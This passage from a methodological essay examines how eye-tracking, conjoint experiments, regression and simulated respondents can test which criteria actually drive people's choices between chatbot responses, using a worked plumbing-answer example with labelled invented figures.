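where $v_L$ and $v_R$ are the values of the two options to that person, $d$ sets the speed and $\theta$ is the discount on the option out of view. For choices between snacks, the best value of $\theta$ was about 0.3. If both snacks are worth 5, then looking left moves the balance left by $5-1.5=3.5$ units, and looking right moves it the same distance back. A person who happens to look left for longer will tend to choose left. Gaze can thus be partly a cause of the choice as well as a consequence of it. Either way,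 the values in the model belong to whole options, so it doesn't identify which quality made an option attractive.

Economists who run choice experiments have long dealt with the gap between what people look at and what they weigh. They study attribute non-attendance, which means ignoring an attribute when choosing. They can detect it by asking people what they ignored, by estimating from people's choices which attributes had no weight, or by recording which attributes people never looked at. These methods often give different results. Maria would say that she ignored layout, and the eye tracker would record no fixation that could be attributed to it, because she saw it from the corner of her eye. But her choices over many pairs would show that layout had a large weight. The tracker would also record that she looked at B's friendly line, even though its tone had no effect on her.

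Balcombe and colleagues found no compelling link between what people valued and what they looked at, but Jenke, Bansak and colleagues (2021), in *Using Eye-Tracking to Understand Decision-Making in Conjoint Experiments*, found that people tended to look more at the attributes that mattered more to their choices. When the researchers added attributes and options to the table, people looked at a smaller share of it, but their choices stayed much the same, so they seem to have skipped mostly what mattered least. The link between gaze and importance is probably weaker for chatbot answers, which mix several qualities into every sentence, than for these tables, which gave each attribute its own labelled cell.

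Gaze data is still useful when an attribute turns out to have no weight. If readers looked at a safety warning every time and it never affected their choices, they probably didn't care about it. But if they never looked at it, they might have cared had they noticed it, and a developer could move the warning to the top of the answer.

Records of what people inspected may also reveal little about how they judge. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had language models predict each of 32 annotators' judgments on new pairs from examples of that person's past judgments. Adding a log of how the person had moved through the page often made the predictions worse, while adding the person's spoken explanations, recorded afterwards over a replay of the session, helped most. The models may have been bad at interpreting logs of clicks and timings. A simpler possibility is that the logs show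 only where people went on the page, while in the spoken explanations people name the qualities they care about.

### A criterion whose evidence nobody saw

Gaze recordings are most useful for ruling out criteria. Maria's written reason and the model's list both mention directness, but a recording of her eyes would show no fixations on "Replace the washer", so directness in that sense could not explain her choice.

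For a group, the same reasoning limits how many choices a criterion can explain. Suppose the tracker records 29 of 40 readers looking at A's opening sentence. It may have missed some of the other 11 reading it. Researchers can measure how often this happens by having readers read a few marked sentences aloud after they finish judging. If the tracker misses 10% of those sentences, then about $29/0.9\approx 32$ readers saw the opening. A criterion about the opening can therefore explain at most 32 of the 40 choices, and possibly none.

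This method only works if the evidence is in a particular place and people have to look directly at it. A reader can see that a list is numbered without looking directly at a number, and can sense that an answer is brusque from any of its sentences. A missing step has no location. Even when the evidence is in a specific sentence, the reader might have picked up the same information elsewhere, so the markers should search the rest of the response for repetitions.

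Timing can strengthen the test. If a reader first looks at the evidence during a final check of the response they already favour, the evidence probably came too late to affect their choice. But it is hard to know when a reader chose. Maria settled on A before reading anything, yet a recording of her reading would look like ordinary deliberation.

Knowing that readers looked at the text relevant to a criterion proves much less than knowing that they didn't. People can fixate on a word without taking it in, or take it in without caring about it. If 38 of 40 readers looked at response B's friendly opening, that is only weak evidence that tone mattered to them, because readers would look at most prominent features of a response anyway.

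### Webcams and highlighted passages

A laboratory eye tracker limits a study to a few dozen people. Webcams allow far more participants but are considerably less precise. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) tested whether webcam gaze data could replace rationales, which are passages that people mark as the basis for an answer. Participants read a paragraph to find the answer to a question, and the researchers checked whether they had looked most at the words of the correct answer.

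The researchers measured this by AUC, here the chance that a word from the answer received more gaze than a word from elsewhere in the paragraph. It averaged around 60% in English and Spanish and 70% in German, compared with 50% for guessing. The task was about as favourable as possible, because participants knew what they were looking for and it was usually only two or three words long. A criterion about tone would be far harder to locate. The researchers also averaged the gaze of everyone who had read a paragraph before scoring it, so a single person's recording would presumably do worse.

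Equipment and eyesight greatly affected the tracker's accuracy. When ten people used the same laptop under the same lighting, accuracy during calibration ranged from 11% to 70%. It averaged 20% for the four who wore glasses and 54% for the other six. A study that drops everyone with poor recordings will therefore drop many people with glasses, who may be older and may read differently. Brandl and colleagues conclude that webcam gaze can't yet fully replace good rationales, but is useful where rationales are impractical to collect.

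A highlight is still a stated reason, so it may be a rationalization. If asked to highlight what made her choose A, Maria might well mark "Replace the washer", even though she had not read it before choosing. Researchers could record gaze while people choose, then ask for highlights afterwards. If the recording was precise enough, a highlight on words the person never looked at while choosing would be good evidence of a rationalization.

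Mouse movements are another cheap substitute. Chang and colleagues recorded webcam gaze and mouse movements while 59 online workers questioned chatbots about topics of their choice, then tried to predict which of two responses the workers preferred.

| Information used | Accuracy on 695 pairs |
|---|---|
| Text alone | About 55% |
| Gaze and text length | 61% |
| Mouse and text length | 63% |
| Gaze, mouse and text length | 64% |

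The gains may be somewhat inflated. Chang and colleagues picked their 50 best measures using all the data, including the pairs they later tested on, and accuracy with the full set of measures was only 61%. Mouse measures probably did well because people have to scroll through a long response to read it. For short responses, mouse and eye measures were only weakly related. These measures describe how long people spent on a response and how far they got through it, so they can help predict a choice without connecting it to any criterion.

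The blurred page in *Tracing How Annotators Think* gives better information about individual words, because people can read only what the mouse uncovers. Some participants complained that it slowed them down. It also changes what they can notice at a glance, so it would be a poor way to study headings or layout.

### Reward models that use predicted gaze

Some reward models use predicted rather than recorded gaze. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate model, trained on recordings of people reading ordinary texts, to predict measures such as how long a reader would spend on each word. Its method, GazeReward, converts these predictions into the same kind of numbers that represent the text and gives both to the reward model. On OASST1, this raised accuracy from about 66% to 70% or 71%. On HelpSteer2, the best versions raised it from about 54% to 62%.

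GazeReward calculates its predicted reading times from the prompt and response, which the reward model already had, so the gain can't come from knowing where the annotators looked. The predictions may lead the model to give more weight to unusual or difficult words that it would otherwise underuse. The extra inputs might also help for reasons unrelated to reading. The researchers compared GazeReward with the same reward model without gaze. Comparing it with a version whose predictions were shuffled between words would show whether the reading times themselves were responsible.

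Predicted gaze can't test a criterion either, because it would be the same for Maria as for a reader who cared only about tone, but it could be a good baseline. If the model predicts that an average reader will spend two seconds on B's opening line, and people comparing the responses spend four, at least the difficulty of reading the words doesn't explain the extra two seconds. Researchers would need to train the model on chatbot answers first, since predictions from a model trained on ordinary texts may be wrong about how people read a numbered list.

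## Varying attributes to find which ones change choices

Researchers can test whether a quality affects people's choices by changing it and seeing whether people choose differently. Eye-tracking can't show this effect, though it can rule a criterion out. Conjoint experiments test several qualities at once by varying them together. Marketing researchers have used the method since the early 1970s to find out which features make people buy a product, and political scientists now use it to study how people choose between candidates.

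### Separating qualities that occur together

Suppose directness is the only quality readers care about, and they choose direct answers 60% of the time and indirect ones 40%. Suppose also that, in ordinary data, 80% of answers with numbered lists are direct, compared with 20% of those without. Answers with lists would then win $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=56\%$ of the time, and answers without lists 44%. Lists would seem to raise the win rate by 12 percentage points, even though readers don't care about them.

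Now suppose a researcher tosses one coin to decide whether an answer has a list and another to decide whether it is direct. Half the answers with lists and half of those without will be direct, so both groups will win 50% of the time and the false effect disappears. Random assignment also prevents false effects from qualities nobody measured, provided adding the list doesn't change them.

Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, call attributes "aliased" when a study changes them together. They criticize an experiment on attitudes to immigration in which researchers changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin at the same time, so nobody could tell which change had affected people's responses. In their own experiment, 311 people each saw six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates, with eight attributes such as age, religion and income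 assigned at random. Although there were 186,624 possible candidates, 1,733 recorded comparisons were enough for useful estimates because every comparison gives information about all eight attributes.

### The average marginal component effect

To define the AMCE of a numbered list, imagine two responses that are identical except that one has the list. Each competes against the same opponent, and the effect of the list is the difference in their chances of being chosen. The AMCE averages this difference over all the other attributes and all the opponents:

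$$\text{AMCE}=\sum_c p(c)\,\big[\Pr(\text{chosen}\mid\text{list},c)-\Pr(\text{chosen}\mid\text{no list},c)\big]$$

Here $c$ is one combination of the response's other attributes and the opponent's attributes, and $p(c)$ is how often that combination occurs.

If a researcher assigns each attribute independently and at random, the calculation is simple. Suppose readers compare 500 pairs, and a coin toss decides whether each response has a list. Readers choose 285 of the 500 responses with lists and 215 of the 500 without. These shares, 0.57 and 0.43, are called marginal means, and the AMCE is the difference between them, 0.14. Its standard error is

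$$\sqrt{\frac{0.57\times0.43}{500}+\frac{0.43\times0.57}{500}}\approx0.031$$

which gives a 95% range of about 0.08 to 0.20.

A list makes a bigger difference in a direct contest with a plain paragraph than an AMCE of 0.14 suggests. In about half the pairs, the coin tosses give both responses a list or neither, so these pairs add about 125 wins each to the totals for responses with and without lists, whatever readers think of lists. In the other 250 pairs, the response with the list wins 160 times, or 64%.

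The standard error is also probably too small. A reader who likes lists will keep choosing them, so 500 choices by 50 readers contain less information about readers in general than 500 choices by 500 readers. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend clustering the standard errors by person to allow for similarities among each person's choices. If 50 readers judged ten pairs each, and their liking for lists led to a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same reader, the standard error would rise by a factor of $\sqrt{1+9\times0.1}$ to about 0.043, and the range would widen to 0.06 to 0.22.

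Besides random assignment, the method assumes that people's choices don't depend on the pairs they saw earlier or on the order of the two responses. Someone who has just read about shutting off the water will judge the next answer about a tap differently, so each reader should see each prompt only once. Researchers can check these assumptions by comparing estimates from early and late pairs, and from responses shown on the left and right of the screen. They don't need to assume anything about how people combine attributes, because the AMCE is valid whether readers add up every quality or go by one.

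The AMCE does depend on $p(c)$. Suppose adding a list raises a long answer's chance of being chosen by 24 percentage points and a short answer's by 4. If half the answers are long, the AMCE is 0.14, but if 90% are long, it is 0.22, even though readers' preferences are the same. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest making every combination of attributes equally common unless there is a good reason not to. A developer who wants to know how lists affect a product's users would have a good reason to use the frequencies in the product's real answers instead.

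### Turning criteria into edits

Most conjoint experiments present the options in a table, with a labelled row for each attribute. That would be a poor test here, because a row labelled "Tone: friendly" would show what people think of friendliness as an idea, and a row about layout would make Maria think about something that normally affects her without her noticing. The attributes need to be part of complete responses.

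For the dripping tap, the edits might look like this:

| Attribute | One version | Other version | What else might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | Numerals and line breaks | The same sentences in a paragraph | Space on the screen |
| Repair named first | "Replace the washer" comes first | The same sentence comes last | The answer gains a closing summary |
| Water step included | A sentence about shutting off the water | An equally long sentence about storing spare washers | The replacement may seem irrelevant |
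| Friendly opening | A sympathetic first line | A neutral first line of the same length | The sympathy may sound fake |
| Longer explanations | An extra sentence on each step | No extra sentences | The amount of information |

The model's list didn't include length. An experiment that varied only the listed criteria could show that some had no effect, but not that the model had missed any. Readers' comments and think-aloud transcripts are good sources of attributes to add.

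People who won't take part in the main experiment should then check the edits. They compare the two versions on every quality in the study without knowing which quality the researcher meant to change. If they find the numbered version more complete, someone has to check whether the wording also changed. A rewriting model may have added a step, in which case the edit is faulty. If the words are identical, the numbering itself makes the text seem more complete, and that impression counts as part of its effect.

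Some pairs in which one response has only been paraphrased are also worth including. If paraphrasing alone changes people's choices, a small effect from any other edit may also come from the change in wording.

Some combinations of attributes make no sense, such as a 20-word answer that explains six steps at length. In a study of immigration, Hainmueller and colleagues excluded research scientists with no college education for this reason. Excluding combinations has to be accounted for in the analysis. For example, if only longer answers can have lists, researchers should compare answers with and without lists only among the longer ones.

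### Comparing the estimates with the rubric

A rubric's weights are in different units from AMCEs, since you can't tell from a weight of 3 for accuracy how often an accurate response will win. The simplest solution is to have a judge model apply the rubric to the same pairs and calculate AMCEs from its choices. The figures below are invented and assume 1,500 pairs, with a 95% range of about 0.05 either side of each AMCE estimated from readers' choices.

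| Attribute | AMCE for readers | AMCE for the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Water step included | +0.09 | +0.30 |
| Repair named first | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| Friendly opening | −0.06 | +0.15 |
| Numbered steps | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Longer explanations (not in the rubric) | +0.11 | +0.02 |

The rubric counts the friendly opening as a plus, but that opening puts readers off. The effect of naming the repair first could be positive or negative, but its range of −0.04 to +0.06 rules out anything close to the rubric's 0.22.

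The rubric also ranks its criteria poorly. Numbered steps matter most to readers, but the rubric ranks them last of its four criteria, and the correlation between the two rankings is −0.2. A rank correlation is a crude measure with only four criteria, so researchers should report the individual effects as well.

Comparing effect sizes takes more care because people are inconsistent, which shrinks all their AMCEs, while a judge model may apply a rubric very consistently. Ratios are therefore more informative than raw differences. Including the water step affects readers' choices about two-thirds as much as numbering the steps does, but it affects the rubric-based choices nearly four times as much as numbering does. Effect sizes also depend on the edits, so adding a paragraph to each step would probably have had a different effect from adding a sentence.

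### Regression on choices people have already made

Many studies of AI responses fit a regression to existing choices instead of running an experiment. In an early example, *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) took 5,240 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and used GPT-4-Turbo to score them on most of 29 properties. They reported each result as the chance that a response wins if it is better on one property and equal on the rest. A response with fewer severe errors had a 62.9% chance of winning when people judged and a 76.2% chance when GPT-4-Turbo did. Fewer minor errors made no clear difference to people, and they disliked responses that admitted the model's limits.

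However, nobody had changed one property while holding the others constant. A response without severe errors probably came from a better model, which may have written a better answer in ways the 29 properties didn't capture. The regression also assumed that each property has a separate effect, which Li and colleagues acknowledge could hide interactions.

The researchers did run one test closer to an experiment. They instructed four models to write responses with the three properties people liked most for that type of question, or the three they liked least, and two of the researchers compared the responses with a fixed set of answers to 80 questions. Asking for the most-liked properties raised the models' win rates by 0 to 3.75 percentage points, or at most three questions, while asking for the least-liked lowered them by 2.5 to 20 points. The models' responses may already have had the popular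 properties, leaving little to gain. Still, the small gains are a reason to be careful about telling a developer that more of a property with a high coefficient will please users.

Correlated features cause another problem. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), a study of language models' choices, notes that a regression can move weight from one feature to a correlated one that predicts better. If nearly all direct answers also have lists, small changes in the data can determine whether the regression attributes choices to directness or to lists.

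In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) measured the same nine style features in three datasets and found that a different set of features had significant effects on people's choices in each. A one-unit increase in richness of information raised the odds of a response being chosen by 88.6% in ArenaPref and 68.3% in Chatbot Arena, but had no significant effect in MultiPref. Figurative language had a significant effect only in Chatbot Arena. The people in these datasets may have different tastes, or the features may have been correlated with different unmeasured qualities in each dataset. Showing the same edited responses to all three groups would help distinguish these explanations.

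Researchers still use such regressions. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compares human and model judges this way, and *DSArena* (2026) uses 2,038 human votes to look for features of data-science reports that correlate with winning. Regression is a low-effort way to find attributes worth testing in an experiment.

### Controlled edits with human judgments

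No published study appears to have built a full conjoint experiment around a model's list of criteria. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) came fairly close by editing one feature at a time: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). GPT-4o rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. People compared the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, so that other effects of rewriting would not be mistaken for the effect of the feature.

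For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The table shows how often people chose the version with more of the feature, excluding pairs without a clear majority. It also shows how often reward models chose that version, and how often the response with the feature won in ordinary training data when the other response lacked it.

| Feature | People, ordinary pairs | People, edited pairs | Reward models, edited pairs |
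|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 65.5% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Length | Not reported | 33.7% | 60.1% |

A regression on the ordinary pairs would probably have found a mild preference for jargon, but people chose the version with more jargon in only 20.9% of the 91 edited pairs. The 95% range for that figure is about 13% to 29%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Ordinary responses with technical terms may also tend to be more expert, which could explain the difference. But the ordinary and edited pairs came from different sources, and some of the added jargon was extreme, such as an edit that turned a remark about healthy blood pressure into "hemodynamic homeostasis". A milder edit might have had little effect on people's choices.

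The result for length seems to contradict PRISM, where longer responses got higher ratings. The likely reason is that GPT-4o was told to make the response longer without changing anything else, which mostly means padding it, while longer responses in PRISM probably contained more information. People can like thorough answers but dislike padded ones, so a criterion such as "is longer" can't be tested until someone decides what the extra words will contain.

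The edits also changed more than they were supposed to. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example for length, a short sentence about exercise gains pompous phrases such as "muscular fortification", along with new facts about cortisol and 30 minutes of daily activity. Readers who rejected the longer version may have been objecting to its jargon rather than to its length. In the appendix, the instruction given for removing structure is actually the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying mistake, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, people were comparing a structured answer with one that had lost its friendly language.

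Participants also had to justify every choice in detail, which may have pushed them towards differences that are easy to describe. The experiments varied one feature at a time, so they can't show whether people mind jargon less in a well-structured answer.

### Averages that cancel out

An AMCE near zero can mean that nobody cares about an attribute or that people disagree about it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), 14,239 people in seven countries chose between proposals for regulating AI. On average, they preferred international rules to national ones by about three percentage points. But Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

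An attribute can have a clearly positive AMCE even if most people dislike it. Suppose a friendly opening makes 60% of readers 5 percentage points less likely to choose a response and the other 40% 20 percentage points more likely. The AMCE is then $-0.03+0.08=+0.05$.

Researchers should decide in advance which groups to compare, and they should compare marginal means as well as AMCEs. An AMCE measures the effect of one version of an attribute relative to a baseline version. If two groups differ only in how much they dislike plain paragraphs, and plain paragraphs are the baseline, the groups will seem to disagree about lists and headings.

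Effects can also cancel within one person. A reader might like lists in answers to practical questions and dislike them in answers about grief. Hainmueller and colleagues define an interaction effect as the difference between an attribute's AMCEs under two conditions. If the AMCE of a list is 0.24 in long answers and 0.04 in short ones, the interaction is 0.20. Each of those AMCEs is estimated from half the data, so the interaction's standard error is about twice that of the overall AMCE, and estimating it equally precisely takes about four times as many judgments.

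That makes it impractical to check every possible interaction separately. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, instead test whether an attribute matters in any way at all. Their method, the conditional randomization test, would work like this for lists:

1. Fit a flexible machine-learning model to the choices and record how much the lists help it to predict them, including through interactions.
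2. Reassign the lists at random, using the same rule as in the experiment. Leave the choices and the other attributes as they were.
3. Fit the model again and record the same measure.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the reassigned lists help as much as the real ones.

If lists have no effect of any kind, the real assignment is just another random assignment and shouldn't stand out. If 11 of 999 reassignments help the machine-learning model predict choices at least as much as the real one does, the p-value is $(11+1)/(999+1)=0.012$. The p-value is valid even if the model is wrong about how people choose, though a poor model will miss real effects.

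Ham and colleagues applied the test to a study of 1,583 people choosing between political candidates. The AMCE of a candidate's gender was close to zero in congressional elections, and the original researchers had concluded that voters discriminated only in presidential ones. Using the test, Ham and colleagues found that gender did matter in congressional elections. The test doesn't show who discriminates or when, so researchers still have to look for the particular groups or interactions. But it can keep them from dropping a criterion just because its average effect is small.

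### When the experiment draws attention to the edit

When two responses are identical except that one opens with a sympathetic line, readers will compare the openings, even if they would not normally notice them. Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, argue that experiments of this kind can exaggerate an attribute's effect, reverse it or change which attribute seems most important.

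Fu and Li model a choice as a weighted sum of a person's opinions of each attribute, with weights that add up to one. If someone normally gives ten attributes equal weight, each has a weight of 0.1. If an experiment shows them only two, each could have a weight of 0.5, and the same difference in one attribute would count five times as much. The model predicts that an attribute's effect should shrink or reverse as the number of attributes grows. Fu and Li found support for this in existing data and in their own new experiments. They also cite research in Brazil in which voters punished corruption in a survey but did nothing when they received the same information about their own mayor.

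The distortion may often be modest, since the people in Jenke and colleagues' eye-tracking study made nearly the same choices when the tables had more attributes. For chatbot answers, the best precaution is to start from two different responses and vary several attributes in each, so that no edit stands out. Researchers could also show some readers pairs with a single edit. If a friendly opening has an effect of 0.12 in those pairs and 0.03 in pairs with many differences, 0.03 is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

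### Estimating one person's weights

The same calculation works for a single reader, but it needs many judgments. If coin tosses decide the attributes and the choices are fairly even, the standard error of one person's AMCE is about $0.71/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pairs.

| Pairs judged by one person | 95% range around the estimate |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.31 |
| 100 | ±0.14 |
| 200 | ±0.10 |
| 800 | ±0.05 |

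A reader who always chose by layout would have an AMCE of 0.5 for numbered steps, the largest possible in this design, and 20 pairs would be enough to detect it. A researcher could therefore show someone like Maria that layout affects her choices, even if she sincerely denies it. Detecting subtler preferences would take hundreds of pairs, and her tastes might change or she might lose patience before she finished. Giving exactly one response in every pair a list would roughly halve the number of pairs needed to study lists.

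A hierarchical model can also reduce the number of judgments needed from each reader by using data from the others. It estimates the average effect and how much people vary around it, then moves each person's estimate towards the average. Suppose the average effect of lists is 0.14, people's true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15, and a reader with 20 pairs has an estimate of −0.10. With so little data, the model moves this about halfway to the average, to 0.03. With 100 pairs, it would move the same estimate only to −0.06. The adjusted estimates are more accurate on average, but they can make an unusual reader look more typical than that reader is.

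Chevi and colleagues also tried to relate people's preferences to their personalities. Ten people each made 60 choices, using sliders to adjust one feature of an answer's style at a time while the others stayed fixed. After filtering, 162 of the 600 choices were left. The study covered nine style features, five personality traits and trust in language models, which gives 54 possible pairings. More extraverted people preferred less figurative language, for example, but with ten people, one or two unusual participants could produce such a result. Chevi and colleagues call the study preliminary and advise caution.

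Researchers will find far too many false effects if they keep checking the results and stop collecting judgments as soon as a criterion looks significant. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, give wider ranges for each effect that stay valid however often someone checks. In their simulations and a large experiment on asylum seekers, studies could often stop early, in many cases with samples more than 25% smaller on average. They suggest stopping either when an effect is clearly different from zero or when its range is narrow enough. Stopping at a chosen width suits a test of model-generated criteria better, because finding that a criterion has almost no effect is also a useful result.

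### Replacing people with simulated respondents

People tire after a few dozen pairs, so it would be useful if language models could make the choices instead. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* by repeating six published conjoint studies on topics such as immigration, housing and women in politics. The studies included 13 experimental setups in total. The researchers gave each of five models the original participants' demographic details and the same options to choose between.

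| What Hung and colleagues compared | Result |
|---|---|
| How often each version of an attribute appeared among the chosen options | Close to people's choices in every setup, for every model |
| Direction of the AMCEs | Usually right for around 70% of attributes or more |
| Size of the AMCEs | Often wrong by more than 0.05 on average |
| Effects within subgroups | Less reliable than overall effects |
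| Choices by individual participants | No model passed in any setup tested |

The good result in the first row means little. In the example of 500 pairs, a model that chose at random would pick lists half the time, compared with 57% for people. It would score about 0.05 on the researchers' measure of distance between the model's choices and people's, below their cut-off of 0.3. Errors of 0.05 in the AMCEs are much more serious, because 0.05 was the median AMCE in a review of 15 highly cited conjoint experiments.

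Predicting individual choices was a harder test than most uses require, since the models had only people's demographics, and people don't always repeat their own choices. But the estimates also varied between models by more than sampling error would explain, so a researcher could get a different answer by switching models. Hung and colleagues deliberately used older or cheaper models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and stronger ones might do better. However, the published results may have been in the models' training data, which would have made the task easier.

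Simulated respondents have a further weakness when they are used to test model-generated criteria. The model that wrote "names the repair in the first sentence" and the model that plays the reader have probably learned similar ideas about what makes a good answer. If the simulated readers prefer direct answers, that might only show that the two models agree. Simulated readers are more useful in a pilot, where they can help find edits that leave a response incoherent before anyone pays people to read it.

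## Combining the tests in one study

A criterion can pass one test and fail another. For example, Maria gives directness as her reason, although she never read the sentence it depends on. Researchers who run several tests on the same kind of choices can see which results conflict and work out why. No published study appears to have run all the tests on a model's list of criteria, but several have combined two or three.

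### How well the methods have agreed

Economists often track people's eye movements during choice experiments and question them afterwards. In *Examining the Relationship Between Visual Attention and Stated Preferences*, Balcombe, Fraser and colleagues (2017) had 99 people make 24 choices each between food products that differed in five attributes, such as price and country of origin. Participants then said which attributes they had ignored and ranked all five by importance. These two reports were consistent for 89% of people, but for only 36% was the report of ignored attributes consistent with how long they had looked at each one. A person was probably counted as inconsistent if even one attribute was out of order, so the 36% may overstate the conflict. Still, the correlations between looking at an attribute and claiming to have used it were only 0.12 to 0.35. One person claimed to have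 ignored price but repeatedly looked back at it.

The 89% is a reason not to count written reasons and approval as independent confirmation of each other. One person's answers to two questions are likely to agree whether or not they are right.

Balcombe, Fraser and McSorley (2013), in *Visual Attention and Attribute Attendance in Multi-Attribute Choice Experiments*, found much the same with 40 people. Only one participant never looked at the price, yet that person listed it as one of the two attributes they had used. Self-reports and gaze data each improved the statistical model of people's choices, so neither could replace the other.

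Gaze and choices agreed somewhat better when researchers tracked the eyes of 122 people choosing between presidential candidates. For each person, the researchers ranked the attributes twice, by how often the person looked at them and by how much they affected the person's choices. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.32. Each ranking came from only 20 choices, so the real agreement was probably higher. In *Investigating Consumer Preferences for Production Process Labeling Using Visual Attention Data*, Wei, Khachatryan and Rihn (2019) found only a weak link between gaze and the real bids that 53 people made for garden plants.

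In Jagemann, Hegner and Hirschfeld (2026), *The Role of Rating Valence in AI Skin Cancer App Acceptance*, 76 people looked at an app store page and then rated the importance of five kinds of information on it. Higher importance ratings were correlated with longer looking times only for reviews ($r=0.28$, $p=0.01$), and the evidence for that correlation is borderline after allowing for five tests.

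Self-reports can also conflict with choices. *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?* inferred from 1,432 people's choices how much of the information they had considered. The statistical model classed 234 of them as ignoring the attributes, but 55.6% of those who answered a question about it said they had considered the whole description. The model may have misclassified some people, though the 234 spent only about half as long on the choices as people it classed as using all the information. The close match that Morris and colleagues found between stated and fitted weights is unusual by comparison.

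For AI responses, the most informative comparison is Chen and colleagues' analysis of PRISM. Whether people's stated values matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first used features of the text, such as counting numbers and names as a sign of factuality. People who said a quality was important to them didn't reward these features more than other people did, but they did give relatively higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. If the researchers had used only the text features, they might have concluded that people don't know what they value.

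More specific statements better predicted how much people rewarded length. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less, while people's priorities among the seven general qualities didn't predict how much they rewarded it. The reasons people gave for a choice closely matched how they perceived the response, but had almost no relation to its measured features.

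### A study of repair answers

Suppose researchers give a language model 500 preference pairs about home repairs, and it lists accuracy, directness, tone and formatting as the criteria people use to choose. A study could test that list as follows (all figures are invented).

1. The researchers write down the claim and whom it describes. Here, the claim is that each quality changes which answer adults choose when they compare two answers to a repair question. It describes readers as a group, because a dozen choices reveal little about one person. When Chen and colleagues estimated people's weights from two halves of their conversations, the correlation between the halves was only 0.02.
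2. They freeze the model's list, including definitions and the rule for combining the criteria. If they could redefine "directness" after reading people's comments, they could make it fit. They add length as a fifth attribute because it so often predicts choices, and reserve 100 prompts for a final test.
3. Two hundred readers choose between 12 pairs of ordinary answers each, in silence. Nobody asks for reasons yet, because explaining a choice can change the next one. The choices should have consequences if possible, such as deciding which repair guide the reader receives. *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making* cites evidence that people then use up to 20% more of the information they see.
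4. The same readers judge two more pairs and write their reasons straight after each one, before anyone shows them the model's list.
5. Forty new readers think aloud while they judge, and another 40 read silently in front of an eye tracker. Nobody does both, because speaking would make their eye movements less typical.
6. Another 240 readers judge 12 pairs each in which coin tosses decide the five attributes. This experiment comes after the comments and recordings because those may suggest other attributes to vary.
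7. A hundred of these readers return to judge a few new pairs and say which criteria made them choose as they did. Approval comes last because reading the list could change how people judge. By then the edits have also revealed real differences that don't affect choices, which the researchers can use as false criteria.

### The results

In the table, prediction is how often a criterion's votes match the silent choices. The next two columns show how many readers wrote about each quality and how many mentioned it aloud. Gaze is the time readers spent looking at the marked evidence, divided by the time they spent looking at control regions. The 95% interval for each AMCE extends about 0.04 either side of the estimate.

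| Attribute | Prediction | Wrote it | Voiced it | Gaze | AMCE | Approved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 44% | 55% | 1.6 | +0.16 | 83% |
| Directness | 55% | 9% | 8% | 1.5 | 0.00 | 52% |
| Tone | 54% | 41% | 35% | 1.3 | +0.01 | 64% |
| Formatting | 51% | 14% | 15% | No clear region | +0.02 | 49% |
| Length | 61% | 4% | 5% | No clear region | +0.13 | 27% |

Readers approved 50% of the plausible but false criteria, so that is the figure to compare with the last column.

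Accuracy passes every test. Readers looked at essential steps, such as shutting off the water, and talked about them, and they chose differently when the edit removed one.

Tone would look almost as good to a team that only asked readers about it. Two in five readers wrote about tone and nearly two-thirds said it made them choose the answer they did, but changing it hardly affected their choices. Readers may like friendly answers without choosing on that basis. Before removing tone from the list, the researchers should check that readers could tell the friendly version from the neutral one, because an edit too mild to notice would also have had little effect.

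Length shows the opposite pattern. An extra sentence on each step made an answer 13 percentage points more likely to be chosen, though hardly anyone mentioned length. Some readers may have called such answers "thorough", so the coders should check how they coded that word. The effect may also depend partly on perceived accuracy, since people in PRISM saw longer responses as more factual.

In *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026) point out that a conjoint experiment can't show how much of one attribute's effect comes from changing people's beliefs about another. They suggest adding a simple experiment that measures those beliefs. Here, researchers could show each reader one answer, with or without the extra sentences, and ask how accurate it seems. They would still need further assumptions to estimate how much of the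 effect comes through perceived accuracy.

People look at directness but don't choose by it. The edit moved "Replace the washer" from the beginning of the answer to the end. Readers spent extra time on that sentence, perhaps because they wanted to know what the repair was, but its position didn't affect their choice.

Formatting mattered only to some readers. Among the 30% who had never done a plumbing repair, numbered steps had an AMCE of +0.12 (range about 0.05 to 0.19). Among the rest, the AMCE was −0.02. The researchers planned this comparison in advance rather than finding it by trying one group after another.

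The corrected decomposition is:

- Readers prefer answers that include the essential steps.
- They prefer answers that explain each step more fully, though they rarely give this as a reason.
- Readers new to plumbing repairs also prefer numbered steps.

It omits directness and tone. The second point isn't worded as "longer answers" because the added sentences contained information. Padding might have put readers off, as it seems to have done in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment.

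### What each conflict means

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do with the criterion |
|---|---|---|
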